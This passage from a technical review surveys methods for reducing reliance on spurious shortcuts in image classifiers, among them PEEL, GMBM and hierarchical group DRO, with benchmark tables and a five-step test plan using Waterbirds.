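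Other methods from before 2026 performed poorly on a version of CelebA where both gender and age were correlated with smiling. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 34.8% to 53.8% for five earlier debiasing methods, compared with 46.9% for standard training. The method that reached 53.8% also lowered accuracy on ordinary test data from 96.6% to 79.6%.

#### Methods built for several shortcuts

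Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method for cases where the kinds of shortcut are known but not labelled. It makes edited copies of the training images, some with swapped backgrounds and some with swapped objects, and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of shift a test image shows, and the method uses that estimate to weight the last layers. Its usual accuracy on UrbanCars was 96.7%, which fell by 2.1 points when the background was wrong, 2.7 when the object was wrong and 5.9 when both were wrong.

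Alavi's method, PEEL, also trains on edited images, but first tests which edits matter. PEEL keeps an edit if it changes the model's score more than an irrelevant edit does, and if a hand-checked sample shows that the edits do not change the task feature. PEEL's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 94.1%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 86.9% for last-layer retraining. The 86.9% is far above the 2023 result, in which last-layer retraining with both labels correctly classified only about 45% of the images with two wrong cues. The two studies may have refitted the layer on different data.

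PEEL's result depends on exact edits, which are possible because UrbanCars images are made of pasted parts. Worst-group accuracy was 72.0% in a variant that found its own candidate shortcuts and edited them with an image generator. The hand check also matters. In the watermark experiment, when training randomised only backgrounds and 5% of the edits also replaced the bird by mistake, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

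Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), presented at the ECAI conference in 2025, works on representations instead of images. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, train it in two stages:

1. For each known shortcut $j$, a separate encoder learns to predict the shortcut and produces a feature vector $b_j$. The main network produces its own vector $h$. The classifier receives $h + \sum_j \alpha_j b_j$, where the weight $\alpha_j$ is larger for the shortcuts whose vectors are more similar to $h$. Since the encoders already supply the shortcuts, the main network has less reason to learn them.
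2. The classifier then receives $h$ alone. Fine-tuning adds a penalty on how strongly the loss $L$ responds to the part of each $b_j$ that is perpendicular to $h$:

$$\lambda \sum_j \left(\nabla_h L \cdot r_j\right)^2, \qquad r_j = b_j - \frac{h^{\top} b_j}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

The first stage resembles the adapter training in which a second module supplies the pose, and the second stage resembles RR-ClArC with several directions. After training, only the main network remains.

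The table compares it with standard training and BAdd, the strongest earlier method in most of the tests. In the digit images, both the digit's colour and the background colour are shortcuts. In the other two datasets, the task is to recognise a person's gender, and the scores are for images in which the named shortcut is misleading.

| Test | Standard training | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colours match in 90% of training images | 82.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
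| Digits, 95% | 57.9% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, 99% | 25.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, lipstick | 89.1% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 84.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| COCO, sports objects | 64.6% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 67.4% | 83.1% | 82.4% |

GMBM improved on standard training for both shortcuts in each photograph dataset, so suppressing one did not visibly strengthen the other. Its lead over BAdd was small on CelebA, and it was slightly behind BAdd on kitchen objects, although Dwivedi and colleagues describe it as ahead of all baselines. They scored the two shortcuts separately in the photographs, which leaves out the images where both mislead. GMBM needs training labels for every shortcut it removes, and none of these tests includes an unlabelled shortcut.

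### When a group changes from within

A list of groups can be complete and still fail if the minority group looks different after deployment. With 56 waterbirds on land, the training set can easily lack a whole family of species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, presented at ICLR 2026, extends group DRO to cover some of these changes. It trains against the worst distribution in a set with two levels:

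$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g Q_g \;:\; q \in \Delta_m,\;\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \text{ for every } g \right\}$$

The shares $q_g$ can take any values, as in ordinary group DRO, but each group's training distribution $P_g$ can now change to another distribution $Q_g$. The limit on the distance $W_\infty$ means, roughly, that each example's feature vector can move by at most $\epsilon_g$ while its label stays the same. If every $\epsilon_g$ is zero, the set is the same as in group DRO.

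The radius is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, the same form as group DRO's adjustment for group size. In Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is 7.9 times that for landbirds on land.

During training, the algorithm computes each example's features just before the last layer, moves them one step in the direction that raises the loss, and shortens the move if it exceeds the radius. It then updates the group weights and the model as usual, using the loss at the new position. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst move lowers the margin by $\epsilon_g \lVert w \rVert$. An example with a margin of 2 has a logistic loss of 0.127. If $\lVert w \rVert = 1$, a radius of 0.5 lowers the margin to 1.5 and raises the loss to 0.201, so the model continues to learn from minority examples that would contribute little to ordinary training.

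#### The altered minority groups

The researchers changed the minority group in three datasets so that its training and test images differed:

- In coloured digits, the minority images are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in the test.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in training, and seabirds such as gulls and albatrosses in the test.
- In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test.

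| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, altered | Hierarchical version, original | Hierarchical version, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The Waterbirds row uses corrected labels because the usual dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds and the altered version does not. Without the correction, group DRO would appear to do better on the altered version than on the usual one.

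Group DRO lost almost 30 points on CelebA under the glasses shift. Other defences lost about as much. Last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3%, although here it had only training data to refit on. PDE, a method that starts from a balanced subset and gradually adds data, fell from 91.0% to 56.3%. The hierarchical version scored 12.3 points higher than group DRO but still lost 18 points. On Waterbirds, the change of species did little harm to either method.

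The CelebA gain may be less certain than the reported variation of 2 to 3 points between runs suggests. The original test set contains only 180 blond men, most of them without glasses, so the altered group is probably small. The method also covers only changes that move the network's features a small distance, and glasses may have moved some faces further than the radius allowed.

Choosing $\epsilon$ without examples of the future shift is difficult. The researchers ordered each group's training images along one dimension by similarity and held out the 20% at each end in turn. For waterbirds on land, this happened to separate long beaks from short ones. The idea is useful for other methods too, but a group of 56 images leaves only 11 to hold out, so the scores are very noisy.

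*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) also allows for changes within groups and tests this on tabular census data. The method reached 61.3% worst-group accuracy and 71.5% average accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 60% even when the training environments were mixed as unevenly as 90 to 10.

### New domains and unseen shortcuts

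Groups often come from existing records, such as the hospital that took an image. Suppose a colour cast agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images from one hospital and 80% from another. In any mixture of the two, the cast agrees with the diagnosis in 80% to 90% of images. A model that uses only the cast therefore has a worst-group accuracy of 80%, and group DRO would select it over a model that recognises the disease 75% of the time. At a third hospital, where the cast agrees with the diagnosis in 10% of images, the model that uses only the cast is right 10% of the time.

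*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes group DRO as interpolating between the training domains in this way. The paper's test searches for the hardest new domain consistent with the training data and an assumed causal structure. On coloured digits, group DRO's worst-case error was much larger than the usual benchmarks show.

#### Training against some shortcuts and testing on others

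Perhaps a model that learns to resist some shortcuts becomes better at resisting others. The evidence points in both directions.

Alavi trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, and randomised only the first four during training. On test images where some of the other four were misleading and the first four were right, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none. The setting was harsh because the shortcuts were much easier to learn than the animals, but the results show that resistance to some shortcuts does not automatically extend to others.

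Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, got a more encouraging result with pretrained models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 situations in which a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. For example, a person with ski poles is walking, not skiing. They fine-tuned two models on generated images of some situations and tested them on about 25 others:

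| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 7B: held-out shortcuts | Qwen 7B: ordinary questions | Llama 11B: held-out shortcuts | Llama 11B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Images with misleading shortcuts | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Accuracy roughly doubled on shortcuts that the models had not trained on. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But the models may instead have learned to distrust obvious answers, since the obvious answer was wrong in all the misleading images. That would raise accuracy on held-out shortcuts but lower it on ordinary questions, where it did fall by 14 to 17 points. Mixing in ordinary images reduced that drop and kept much of the gain, which suggests that some of the improvement did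 not come from distrusting obvious answers.

Accuracy on held-out shortcuts also rose with the number of different shortcuts in the fine-tuning data. But the researchers kept the size of the data constant by replacing shortcut images with ordinary ones. The share of misleading images therefore rose with the number of shortcuts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

In an earlier example from language models, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained a model to reason the same way with and without one biasing feature in the prompt, which also reduced eight other biases. Transfer was less consistent in Nam and Demszky's later work on teacher ratings, where it often failed for information about the user.

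The main difference between these studies is probably whether the other shortcuts were useful during training. In Alavi's data, the four remaining shortcuts still predicted the label, so the network could lower its loss by using them. Using shortcuts did not lower the loss on the SpuriVerse fine-tuning images, and the models only had to unlearn shortcuts from pretraining. Someone who fine-tunes on biased data is closer to the first situation and can't count on transfer.

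### A test plan

The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the usual evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. The five tests below go beyond this, using Waterbirds as the example. Each compares the defended model with a standard one on the same images.

1. Remove the shortcut by putting the birds on plain grey. If accuracy stays close to the average over balanced groups, the model can do the task without the background. If it drops sharply, either the model needs the background or the edit has made the images strange. Good accuracy here is weak evidence of robustness, since the classifier that relied on logos still got 90% right without them.

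2. Reverse the shortcut by putting every bird on the wrong background. Accuracy below 50% means that the model follows the background more than the bird. If the birds are easier to classify on the wrong background than on the right one, the defence has overcorrected, as a badly estimated filter can. Similar accuracy on both is the result to hope for.

3. Replace the shortcut with a relative, such as a swimming pool for a lake or a city street for a forest. If the model passes the second test and fails this one, the defence has dealt with particular backgrounds rather than backgrounds in general, and the training data need more variety. Relatives can be quite distant. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet models treat a watermark as a sign of a cardboard box, even when its text differs from the text in the training images.

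4. Add a second shortcut. Put a small logo on 90% of the waterbirds and 10% of the landbirds in a copy of the training data, leave it out of the group labels, and train both models again. Then reverse the logo in the test images. If the defended model loses more accuracy than the standard one, the defence makes the model more vulnerable to shortcuts that nobody has labelled. The remedy is to look for other shortcuts in the real data before using it.

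5. Change the minority group's appearance by keeping one kind of waterbird on land, such as gulls, out of training and testing on it. Test gulls on water as well. If the model fails only on land, it still relies on the background for birds it doesn't know well. If it fails on both, it can't recognise gulls, and more varied images will help more than another defence against shortcuts.

A test on the edited images is more informative if it records how much the model's score changes as well as how often its prediction changes. Before balancing, the classifier in the logo example gave a clear waterbird a score of 8.09. Reversing the logo lowered the score to 2.20, so the logo had a large influence even though the prediction stayed the same. Similarly, in Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, a test that counted changed predictions found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a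 test based on scores found all eight.

Each edit also needs a control of the same kind, such as replacing one lake with another lake. When Alavi used minor pixel changes as the control for background swaps, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless swaps, compared with none when the control was of the same kind.
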